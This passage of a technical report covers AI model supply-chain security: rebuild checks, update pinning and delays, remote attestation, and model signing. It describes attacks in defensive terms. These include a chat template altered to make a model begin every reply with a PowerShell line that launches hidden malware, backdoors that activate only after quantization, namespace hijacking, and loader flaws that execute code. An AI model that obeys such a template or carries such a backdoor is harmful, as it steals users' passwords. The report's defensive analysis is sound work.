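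One honest rebuilder can expose a false copy, but several are safer. They should not all use the same infrastructure, since SLSA warns that an attacker could then compromise all of them through one flaw. The log prevents a hub from quietly deleting a report of a mismatch, as it could with the attestation files planned for OMS. The client still needs a current view of the log to find the report.

As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not accepted a proposed change that would turn off contraction by default. Until they do, people who quantize models have to turn it off themselves. Methods that quantize on graphics processors, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be repeatable at all. For these methods, the best evidence may be a hardware report that an approved program processed the stated inputs.

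### Why checking a sample saves little

A rebuilder could try to save work by checking a random sample of superblocks. If an attacker has altered *m* of a model's *N* superblocks and the rebuilder checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one altered superblock is

P ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million superblocks. Suppose the attacker altered 100 of them and the rebuilder wants a 95% chance of detection:

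k = ln(20) × N ÷ m ≈ 3.0 × 27,000,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 810,000

This is only 3% of the superblocks, but each one needs about 800 bytes of digests to prove that it belongs to the file, which adds up to roughly 650 megabytes. The rebuilder also has to authenticate the original weights. With an ordinary digest, this means downloading all 14 gigabytes, at which point it might as well rebuild the whole copy.

Sampling works worst against the most precise attacks. The numbers that the researchers changed in the "hot" example fit in about six superblocks. The rebuilder would have to check about 39% of the model to have a 95% chance of finding an edit that small. If the attacker changed only one superblock, the rebuilder would have to check 95% of the model for the same chance.

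### What rebuilding cannot detect

Rebuilding shows that a copy is a faithful conversion of its source. If the original weights contain a backdoor, every honest rebuilder will reproduce it and report a match. The same applies to a poisoned chat template or a malicious calibration file, because the manifest identifies these inputs but does not show that they are safe.

Attackers can also prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. Sharif cites research in which such an attack succeeded 88.7% of the time, although Liu and Tsai's brief attempt to reproduce one on a small model failed. Whoever quantizes the weights may be honest, and the rounding errors may look normal. Companies should therefore run their safety tests on the quantized copy they intend to use, even if the original has passed. Publishers can also make their own quantized copies, test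 them and list them in the release statement, so that users don't have to trust a stranger's conversion.

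## Deciding how fast to install model and runtime updates

After a publisher signs and documents a new release, each client has to decide when to install it. Installing at once risks picking up a malicious update before anyone has noticed it, but waiting leaves the client exposed to any flaws the update fixes, which attackers can find by studying the fix.

Clients can use one of three update policies. The simplest is to request a model or package by name and take the **latest version**. Hinds and Kammel found that most public projects using Hugging Face's libraries do this. **Pinning** means requesting an exact digest or commit, so nothing changes until someone edits the pin. A **delay**, or cooldown, means accepting a version only after it has been public for a set time.

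| Danger | Follow the latest | Pin to a digest | Delay by a few days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious update under a trusted name | Installs it unless someone removes it first | Safe until someone moves the pin | Safe if someone else catches it in time |
| File that was malicious from the start | Installs it | Installs it and keeps it | Safe if someone else catches it in time |
| Stranger takes over an abandoned name | Installs the stranger's files | Download fails | Safe if someone else catches it in time |
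| Known flaw with a fix available | Gets the fix at the next check | Stays open until someone moves the pin | Stays open for the length of the delay |

Pinning and delay work well together. The pin sets which version runs today, and the delay determines when the pin may change. Neither shows when a distributor is hiding a fix. Detecting that requires the expiry dates described earlier.

### A template that changed after upload

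Düzgün found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories in November 2026. Two came from the Mir2k account, and these received 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

Both models were GGUF files. Software that loads this format reads only the parts that the header lists, so it ignores anything after the last block of weights. Mir2k put a Windows program there. In one model the program was compressed, which Düzgün notes removes the patterns that scanners look for. Safetensors files can't hide a program this way, because the loader rejects a file with bytes left over.

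KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November, when the chat templates were still clean. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with ones containing an instruction for the model to start every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Running that line would extract and start the hidden program, which steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

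A publisher's signature would not have helped, because Mir2k was the publisher and could have signed both the clean and the malicious version. A client pinned to the 24 November revision would have kept the clean template. The hidden program would still have been on its disk, but the model would not have generated requests to run it. However, a client that first pinned the model on the evening of 26 November would have pinned the malicious version.

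The malicious templates were online for between one and three days. Düzgün found all five models still available on 27 November, and KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November. A three-day delay would therefore probably have been just long enough, provided it started from the new revision. If the client had counted from the creation of the repositories, it would have accepted the malicious templates immediately, because the repositories were already four days old. Commit dates aren't reliable either, since Git lets the committer choose them. A company should count from when its own systems first detected the revision.

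Removing a model from one hub also leaves copies elsewhere. On 29 November KIberblick found one of the other three malicious models on Ollama, another distributor, with the same SHA-256 digest and 173 downloads. Companies searching their storage for bad files should therefore search by digest, which also finds renamed copies.

### Names that change hands

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested what happens when someone registers the name of a closed Hugging Face account. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the original accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one such account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. Deploying these models gave them access to the serving environment on both platforms. They also found thousands of open-source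 projects that referred to names anyone could register.

If an owner closes an account, downloads fail and users notice. Closing it is more dangerous if the owner has first transferred the models to a new account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and users have no reason to change their code. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops and clients receive the attacker's files without interruption.

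This exposure lasts as long as a project keeps using the abandoned name, which can be years. Google began scanning daily for orphaned models after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, but the scans protect only models offered through Vertex AI. Pinning is a better defence. The attacker's repository won't contain the pinned commit unless the attacker restores the original files, so the client gets either an error or the intended model. Delaying updates is a weaker defence here, because nobody may be watching a little-used model.

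### Malicious packages caught within hours

Attackers can also reach a model server through the libraries its runtime depends on. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. PyPI, Python's public package index, quarantined them 2 hours 32 minutes after upload, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Clients downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Three days later, malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

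LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the servers and split the time into the periods before and after the first report. LiteLLM's warning also covers anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours.

PyPI estimated from the downloads that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and so took the latest version. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that. The official LiteLLM container was unaffected because it pins its dependencies.

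Testing the package first would not necessarily have been safe. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft of credentials, even if no program ever used the library. An engineer who tested it on an ordinary work laptop could have had cloud and database passwords stolen.

A signature could have helped here, unlike with Mir2k. LiteLLM believes the attacker bypassed its release process and uploaded directly to PyPI. If clients had required provenance from the official process, they would have rejected the packages. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's provenance system only after the attack, and the TanStack attackers showed that an intruder inside the official process can obtain valid provenance.

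The attack appears to have begun with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Companies should therefore pin their scanners as carefully as the software they scan.

Pinning a version number is weaker than pinning a digest, because one version of a Python package can include several files, and someone with a stolen upload token might add another file to an old version. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison (2026) reports. A lock file with digests also protects against files added to newer releases. `pip freeze` doesn't provide this protection because it records only names and versions.

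In September 2026 Willison suggested that delays were probably the best current defence against such attacks, in the hope that someone else would spot them first. But if every client waits three days, there may be nobody to notice an attack first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and some might have come later if everyone had waited. However, security researchers also scan new packages without deploying them, and reports from people PyPI already trusted triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Delays would probably slow detection somewhat but not prevent it.

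### Flaws that let a model run code

The case for speed is strongest for the software that loads and serves models. Hugging Face's transformers library has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is off by default and is supposed to stop a model repository from running its own Python code. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw that let a repository do so anyway:

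1. The attacker adds a field to the model's configuration file, naming a second repository that supposedly contains faster code for part of the model.
2. The library copies every field from the configuration into its own settings, including this one, which was meant for internal use only.
3. The library sees a name in the form "owner/repository", downloads the code from there and runs it.

The attack needed an optional package called kernels, which is common on machines with graphics processors. Pinning the model would not have fully prevented it, because the configuration could name the second repository without fixing its revision. The attacker could publish harmless code there and swap in malicious code later, while the pinned model stayed the same.

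The flaw was in every version released from 29 August 2025 until Hugging Face fixed it on 4 March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives 24 May as the date the flaw became public, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, Pluto Security found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. It attributes this to the fix appearing only as a minor item in the release notes. A client that changes its pinned versions only in response to security warnings would have kept the flaw for all 81 days. A client that updated routinely, even with a thirty-day delay, would have had the fix by 3 April, 51 days before the flaw became public.

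Hugging Face's diffusers library, which loads image and video models, had similar problems. Zaban and Shani (2026) found in *FaceHugger* that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one attack, the repository only had to include a file called `None.py`. When the user hadn't asked for custom code, the loader turned Python's empty value, None, into a file name and ran that file, but the check never looked for it.

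A second attack exploited a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two requests. The library fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository separately. An attacker who controlled a popular repository could add malicious code between the two requests and remove it straight afterwards. If the repository had 100,000 new downloads a day, or about 1.2 a second, each attempt would reach about 0.35 clients on average, so the attacker would need about three attempts per victim. Pinning a revision prevents this attack because both requests then return files from the same commit.

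Zaban and Shani reported both flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix 42 days later, on 30 April. The flaws became public on 14 and 20 May. A client with a three-day delay would have had the fix by 3 May, but one with a thirty-day delay would have remained vulnerable until 30 May, 16 days after the first flaw became public. No attack using these flaws, or the one in transformers, seems to be publicly known.

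Sometimes a flaw becomes public before there is a fix to install. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed a flaw in transformers 65 days after the organisation first reported it. The organisation uses the "0Day" label when no patch is available. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on the machine of anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint. Until a fix exists, clients' only protection is to avoid converting checkpoints from people they don't trust.

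Flaws in serving software are more urgent, because an attacker may be able to reach the server directly instead of waiting for someone to load a malicious model. On 21 April 2026, GitHub published an advisory about a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for serving language and vision models. The flaw let an attacker make the server send requests to other machines. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes later, on one of its decoy servers. Attackers were therefore already looking for vulnerable servers, though an attack on a decoy isn't evidence that anyone lost data.

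The Hacker News (2026) quotes Sysdig's view that this has become common for inference servers and model gateways, even those with few users. Sysdig thinks AI is partly responsible, because a detailed advisory gives a language model most of what it needs to write an attack.

### Comparing no delay, three days and thirty

The table assumes that a client checks for updates once a day and installs any that its policy allows. It compares how the client fares against a malicious version that stays available for 2.5 hours, as LiteLLM's did, and against two flaws whose fixes are released with the public advisory. Attacks on one flaw begin five days after the advisory, and attacks on the other begin after 12.5 hours, as with LMDeploy.

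| Delay | Risk from the malicious version | Time open to attack, first flaw | Time open to attack, second flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About a 10% chance of installing it | None | Up to 11.5 hours |
| 3 days | None | None | 2.5 to 3.5 days |
| 30 days | None | 25 to 26 days | 29.5 to 30.5 days |

The 10% figure is 2.5 hours divided by 24 hours. A system that automatically installs the latest version every hour would be certain to get the malicious one.

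A three-day delay does at least as well as a thirty-day delay in every column. A longer delay helps only against malicious updates that take longer to find, and even thirty days wouldn't have been enough for the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. The cases with known exposure times also make delays look more effective than they are, because they leave out attacks that are still undiscovered.

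Three days is therefore a sensible default for runtimes and their libraries, with a faster route for serious flaws. Servers that strangers can reach over the internet need the faster route most. The loading flaws in transformers and diffusers matter less to a company that loads only a few approved models, because an attacker would first have to get a malicious model approved.

Waiting for others to find a problem is much less useful for weights and adapters than for runtimes. Scanners may catch a hidden program within days, but a trigger trained into the weights may never be found. A company might still wait a week or two before adopting new weights, but it should spend that time running its own tests.

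### An intake procedure

A company can combine these policies in one procedure for every model, adapter and runtime that comes from outside.

Before downloading anything, the company should record which account is expected to publish it, taking the name from the publisher's own website rather than the hub's search results. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* notes that the attackers had probably inflated the number. If the publisher signs its releases, the client should require the publisher's signature. The company should also check regularly that the accounts it relies on still exist, and review a model if its account redirects to another.

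**2. Pinning the revision and keeping a copy.** The company records the full commit and the digest of every file, then copies the files to its own storage so that its servers don't depend on the hub. Any code or second repository that the model refers to needs its own pin. Zaban and Shani found that the transformers library sometimes fetched a model's code from a newer commit than its configuration. It printed a warning but still ran the code. The company also needs to review its pins regularly, perhaps every two weeks, because some security fixes are released without an announcement.

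**3. Refuse code from the repository.** The company accepts weights only in formats such as safetensors, rejects repositories that contain Python files, and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. It can't rely on that setting alone, because OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes another flaw in transformers that let a model's configuration override the user's refusal. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six previously unknown flaws in framework features promoted as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras. The first load should therefore happen on an isolated machine without credentials or a network connection. The lack of a connection would also have stopped the transformers attack, which had to download its code.

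This step is still necessary with an internal copy, because the vulnerable versions of diffusers skipped the check for custom code when loading a model from a local folder.

**4. The company should scan the files.** A client needs both a signature, which shows who sent the file, and a scanner, which looks for known kinds of malicious content. Scanners have large gaps. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the malicious GGUF files, and KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes most large weights. For GGUF files, the company should also check for extra bytes after the weights and compare the template with one it has reviewed. It can configure llama.cpp to use the reviewed template instead of the one in the file.

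Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks for both problems and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The rebuilt file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it and the company has to sign it.

The company's download tool should refuse files flagged as unsafe instead of leaving the decision to each engineer. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found an adapter repository whose files ran commands and collected information about the computer when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged the repository, but anyone could still download it.

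**5. Rolling out in stages.** A company with 1,000 servers might update 10 on the first day, 100 on the second and the rest on the third, comparing errors and outputs with the old version's at each stage. If something goes wrong on the first day, 99% of the servers are still running the old release. This works well against faults and unexpected changes in behaviour, but less well against malware like LiteLLM's, which could steal a cloud password from the first 10 servers that the other 990 may also use. The servers in the first stage should therefore have their own credentials, with as little access as possible.

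**6. Security fixes should skip the delay.** PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, allow this by default. An update should qualify only when a source other than the release itself, such as a vulnerability database, confirms the flaw. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen upload token could label a malicious version "urgent security fix" and get it installed faster than an ordinary one.

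An emergency update skips the waiting period but still needs the identity check, the digest and the scan. Its first stage can last an hour instead of a day. Given the attack on LMDeploy, a reasonable target is to update internet-facing servers within 12 hours of the advisory, which requires someone on call at night and at weekends. If the fix isn't ready by then, the team should take the vulnerable server off the public internet or disable the affected feature. Once every server has the fix, the team can raise the minimum runtime version so that a distributor can't send them the flawed version again.

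## Checking what is loaded and running

A company that has approved a release still has to make sure its servers load the approved files, because files can change on disk after the download check. A later check leaves less time for tampering but usually adds more overhead.

| When the check happens | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At download | One reading of each file | Changes on disk afterwards |
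| Just before each load | A full reading at every start, or about 49 seconds for Kimi K3 with sixteen fast workers | Changes between the check and the load |
| In GPU memory, after loading | Some GPU time and memory, and digests made for the purpose | Later changes, and every file that doesn't go into GPU memory |

### Hashing weights on the GPU

*Sentry* checks weights after they have reached the GPU. It reports that the usual method, hashing them on the CPU, takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Some systems also send weights straight from storage to the GPU, so a CPU check would have to read them separately.

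The software cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one place before hashing would take another 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL. Hashing them where they are takes only 54 extra megabytes and was also the fastest method in most tests.

On a workstation GPU, this method was 11 to 269 times faster than a CPU hashing the weights in sequence. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, the default in OMS, the method was at most 30 times faster on that GPU and 52 times faster on a data-centre GPU. An operator who already hashes many shards in parallel would gain less.

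GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests. Kimi K3 has 1,750 times as many parameters, and an operator would have to spread it over many GPUs. The software runs only on NVIDIA hardware. It also hashes weights as they are laid out in memory, so the digests in an ordinary OMS manifest won't match, and someone has to sign a separate set. If the runtime converts the weights to another number format while loading them, the separate set won't match either. The tokenizer and chat template need a separate check because they stay outside the GPU.

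*Sentry* can authenticate training data too. It keeps a running total of digests for each data source, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so it works on shuffled data. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the processing time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU. But the total is complete only after every item has been processed, and by then the training job has already used the data. If the total doesn't match, the job has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

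### Checking the software around the model

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that checks a model file and the software around it before deserialization, the step in which Python rebuilds a model from a saved file. Checking afterward may be too late, because pickle files can run code during deserialization.

When someone saves a model, the library writes a second file with the model's digest, the Python version, the platform and the versions of up to nine data-science packages. Before loading the model, it compares this record with the current machine. It considers only packages that the model is likely to use, so an unrelated upgrade doesn't trigger a warning. Dhekne tested 14 planned changes, and the library reported the right packages each time. In one test, six unrelated packages changed and it correctly reported nothing. These tests show that the code follows its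 rules, but not how often it would catch a real problem.

Verification took 0.032 seconds for a 10-megabyte file and 3.3 seconds for a file of about a gigabyte. The time grows in proportion to file size, so verifying Kimi K3 at the same rate would take about 80 minutes.

The library suits small models like those that data scientists save with pickle. The nine packages it checks don't include PyTorch or vLLM, and it doesn't record GPU drivers, so for a language model it would compare little more than the Python version and the platform. By default it prints a warning about a mismatch and loads the model anyway, though users can make it stop loading instead. Its optional signature uses a secret that the signer and the verifier share, so any server able to check a record could also forge one.

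Dhekne also replaced a model and its record with older, genuine versions of both, and the library accepted them. The paper acknowledges that the library has no protection against rollback.

### How remote attestation works

These checks all run on the machine they are supposed to protect, so an attacker who controls it can replace the checking program with one that always reports success. With remote attestation, someone on another machine decides whether to trust the first machine, using a report signed by its hardware.

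Meta uses it for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on Meta's servers. The system is meant to keep messages unreadable even to Meta. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the server's owner. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, explains how a user's phone checks a server:

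1. Before the virtual machine starts, a security processor on AMD's chip hashes its firmware, kernel and startup files. The result is called the **measurement**.
2. The startup files contain the digest of the main system image, so a different image won't start. That image includes a loader, which checks each container, model and prompt before using it. The virtual machine also checks a signed report from the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values, and shuts down if they differ.
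3. The phone connects and sends a random number that it will use only once.
4. A program in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and collects the log records of everything it has loaded. The security processor then signs a report with the measurement, the firmware versions, and digests that cover the new public key, the log records and the phone's random number.
5. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key, which is built into WhatsApp. It looks for its own random number, confirms that the connection uses the key in the report, and checks that the firmware is recent enough. It also confirms that every item has a valid log record and that none has expired or been revoked.
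6. If everything passes, the phone sends its messages, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read them.

The log replaces a fixed list of approved software, so Meta can release a new system image every week without updating everyone's phone. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the log and signs each entry. Meta notes that the log lacks the tree of digests that many transparency logs use, so users have to rely more on Cloudflare to keep the record honestly.

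### Getting the weights into the report

The hardware measures only what is present when the virtual machine starts, and the weights usually arrive later. If a company measures runtime 12 but not the weights, a server will produce the same measurement whether it loads weights 6, weights 7 or a stranger's model. The phone can then confirm that the runtime is genuine but not which model will answer.

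One solution is to put the digest of weights 7 in the measured system image and have the loader reject any other weights. The measurement identifies the weights, but every new model needs a new image. Meta instead gives each model its own log entry. The measured loader hashes the model, checks the entry and adds it to every report. Meta can update models without building a new image, but the phone depends on the loader working correctly as well as on the hardware.

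Separate entries also allow a mix-and-match attack. A server could run the newest runtime with an older model whose entry hasn't expired, and each item would pass. To prevent this, the phone's policy would have to state which versions belong together, as a release statement does.

Outside researchers can inspect the programs Meta logs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. The researchers can therefore confirm that a server uses a model Meta logged, but can't examine that model for a backdoor.

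### A truthful report of an old image

Attestation doesn't prevent rollback by itself. Suppose Meta replaced runtime 11 because of a flaw, and an attacker starts the old runtime again on a genuine AMD server. The hardware will sign an accurate report that runtime 11 is running, and the log still contains its original entry. If the phone accepts any logged image, it will send its messages to the flawed software.

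The outcome depends on the phone's policy. Suppose runtime 11 entered the log on 1 June, runtime 12 replaced it on 8 June, and the publisher revoked runtime 11 at noon on 10 June.

| The phone's policy | When it stops accepting runtime 11 |
|---|---|
| Any logged image | Never |
| Any image logged in the past 28 days | 29 June |
| The same, plus a revocation list signed in the past 24 hours | By noon on 11 June |
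| A minimum version of 12 | As soon as the phone receives the new minimum |

Meta combines expiry with revocation. Entries for the system image last for weeks, and those for models last for months because Meta updates models less regularly. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. An attacker who controls the server can keep showing phones the last list from before a revocation, so phones can go on accepting a revoked entry for up to a day.

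Meta says it revokes images that it considers exploitable from outside. Older weights that are merely easier to jailbreak may not meet that standard, so a server could keep using them for months without failing a check.

To stop the server's owner from setting the clock back, Meta's virtual machines get an authenticated time when they start and then keep time with a processor counter that the owner can't change. They use either this time or the phone's, whichever is later.

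Publishers can enforce their own policy by encrypting the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup in which a model stays encrypted until the machine passes remote attestation. The main purpose is to prevent theft, but a publisher could also withhold the decryption key from any server still running runtime 11.

An attacker can reuse an old attestation report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system before launch, when reports didn't include a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine could have copied its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta added the random number as a result.

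### Firmware that is out of date

The report is only as reliable as the firmware that helps produce it, and AMD has to fix flaws in that firmware, as with any other software. Researchers have published ways to extract keys from processors running older firmware.

Meta's phone software originally read the firmware version from the attestation report. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker who had taken over old firmware could make it report a newer version. However, each AMD chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret combined with its firmware version, so old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. AMD also issues a certificate for each key that states the version. Meta's software now reads the version from the certificate and compares it with a minimum.

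That minimum is built into WhatsApp, so raising it probably requires an app update. People who don't update may keep accepting firmware that Meta no longer trusts. Operators need to raise such minimums fairly often. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list a vulnerability in Intel's equivalent firmware in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's confidential virtual machines in April.

### Breaks in the hardware and the software around it

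New firmware doesn't stop every attack. Researchers have also published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's protections. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts physical attacks outside the scope of confidential computing, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. On the NVIDIA GPUs that Meta uses, neither the memory nor the links between GPUs are encrypted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that parts of NVIDIA's system are proprietary and undocumented, which makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses.

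An attacker who extracts the key from a single chip could sign false reports on any computer. Meta therefore logs the identities of the processors it has authorised, so that phones can refuse a chip that someone bought elsewhere. Apple goes further in the part of its Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's data centres. Components there that could leak users' data need attestation from at least two independent vendors, according to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, so breaking one vendor's hardware shouldn't be enough to fake the attestation.

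Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious, and many had nothing to do with broken hardware. In one case, the virtual machine read a settings file after the measurement, so an insider could have used the file to load malicious code without changing the report. In another, the server's owner could have described fake hardware devices to the virtual machine and gained access to its memory. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed and gave an explanation for each.

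NCC Group (2025), another security company, found 21 problems in the same system. It also warned that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies that are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". This seems fair. Remote attestation makes undetected tampering much harder, but companies shouldn't relax their other controls because of it.

### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Devices send data only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log, and Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. Apple can't remove an entry without detection, which helps researchers but also means that flawed releases stay in the log, so devices need another rule for refusing them.

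Publishing the software helped an outside researcher find a flaw in it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry (not the GPU tool of the same name), describes a mistake in the program that sets up Apple's servers. Someone who controlled a server's configuration could write files anywhere on that server during startup. The researcher used this to redirect operating data to an outside machine. The test ran on a simulated server that Apple provides for research, so it isn't evidence that anyone attacked a real one. An attestation of the flawed program would have been truthful, because the program was Apple's own published software. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

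Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, which gave outsiders less to check. An external auditor reviewed the design, and Google said it planned to add more attestation later. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced that the service would also store information between sessions. That data gives attackers another target for rollback. Meta's and Apple's systems avoid this risk by keeping no user data after a request.

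Companies can also buy attested services, such as the one described in the *Security Model* of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Customers have to trust the CPU and GPU makers and Intel's attestation service, which checks the reports. They should also find out which old versions the service they rely on still accepts.

### What an API customer can test

Most customers of a remote API receive neither the files nor an attestation report, so they have to trust the provider about which model produced an answer.

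A provider could in theory attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that this makes a model several orders of magnitude slower, which rules it out for ordinary use.

Customers can instead compare answers statistically. If the weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy, send the same prompts to both, and test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Suppose weights 7 answer "yes" to a certain prompt 60% of the time and weights 6 do so 50% of the time. If *p* and *q* are the two rates, the customer needs roughly

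n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

answers from each source. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the example, n is about 380, so a customer could detect a complete switch to weights 6 in an afternoon.

A partial switch is much harder to detect. The two smaller shares in the table come from Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, one from its worst hour and one from its start.

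| Share of requests that go to weights 6 | Difference in "yes" answers | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | About 380 |
| 16% | 1.6 points | About 15,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | About 5.9 million |

Using many different prompts makes the test more efficient, but the customer still needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect a difference ten times smaller.

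A positive result shows that the API differs from the trusted copy, but not how. The provider might be running old weights, a quantized copy, another chat template or a different sampling setting, and some of these may be harmless. The trusted copy needs the same template and settings as the API, but providers don't always disclose them. A customer who tests every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and should repeat a failed test before complaining.

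A negative result is weaker evidence. It makes a large, general substitution unlikely but can't rule out a backdoor that activates only on a trigger, such as the poisoned templates of Fogel and colleagues. Small differences between legitimate copies, such as quantized copies made on different processors, can be just as hard to detect.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. Customers can make this harder by drawing the prompts from their ordinary work and spreading them over the day.

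If the weights are private, as with the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the customer has no trusted copy to run. The best alternative is to record the model's answers now and compare them with later ones. This can reveal a change, but it can't establish which model the provider was running at the start. If the provider was already serving the wrong weights when the customer made the recording, every later comparison will pass if it keeps serving them.

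## How widely signing and attestation are used

Signing a model protects only the clients that check the signature, and a valid signature doesn't show that the model is current. The table therefore answers four separate questions as of December 2026.

| | Who signs? | Who verifies? | Who publishes provenance? | Who protects freshness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | NVIDIA's catalogue, for NVIDIA's own models; Kaggle, at least as a prototype | Kaggle, on its own servers | No hub by default | No hub, as far as is publicly known |
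| Open-weight publishers | NVIDIA and IBM; unclear for most others | Users who run the tool themselves | Few, and mostly as unsigned declarations | None known |
| Runtimes | Linux distributions, and many projects on PyPI and npm | Linux package managers; less often the installers for programming languages | Many npm packages; PyPI records mainly who uploaded a file | Some Linux distributions |
| Internal pipelines of large labs | Mostly undisclosed | Meta and Apple, on servers for private requests | Mostly undisclosed | Meta, on the same servers |

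### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest. It has used OMS since March 2025 to sign the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so an insider could still change the files between training and signing.

Users could also misread the catalogue's "Signed" badge. One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta released the same bytes.

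Kaggle's progress on signing is harder to determine. In a July 2025 case study, OpenSSF called signing at upload an experiment and a prototype, but also listed Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated OMS. A year later, Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast that Kaggle's upload library generates a signature as soon as someone uploads a model. Neither source includes a count of signed models on Kaggle.

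Hugging Face is the most important hub because of its size, but it doesn't appear to have announced any plan to sign models. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised to help improve the platform's reliability and safety but didn't mention signing, and neither company seems to have taken a public position on signing since. Signing the more than 500 NVIDIA models on the hub would be an easy start, but they make up only about one in 6,000 of its 3 million models.

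Since the deal, critics have faulted Hugging Face for which models it hosts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed. Signing wouldn't keep such models off the hub, but it would stop a distributor from passing one off as the original, provided the client checks for the original publisher's signature.

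IBM gives instructions for verifying signatures on its Granite models. Red Hat demonstrated signing on a Granite model in an April 2025 blog post, but said that technologies on that blog weren't part of its supported products unless stated otherwise. It's unclear whether Google, Meta, OpenAI or the main Chinese labs sign their own open-weight releases. Anyone who depends on one of these models can check the repository for a signature file, then the publisher's own website for the expected signer.

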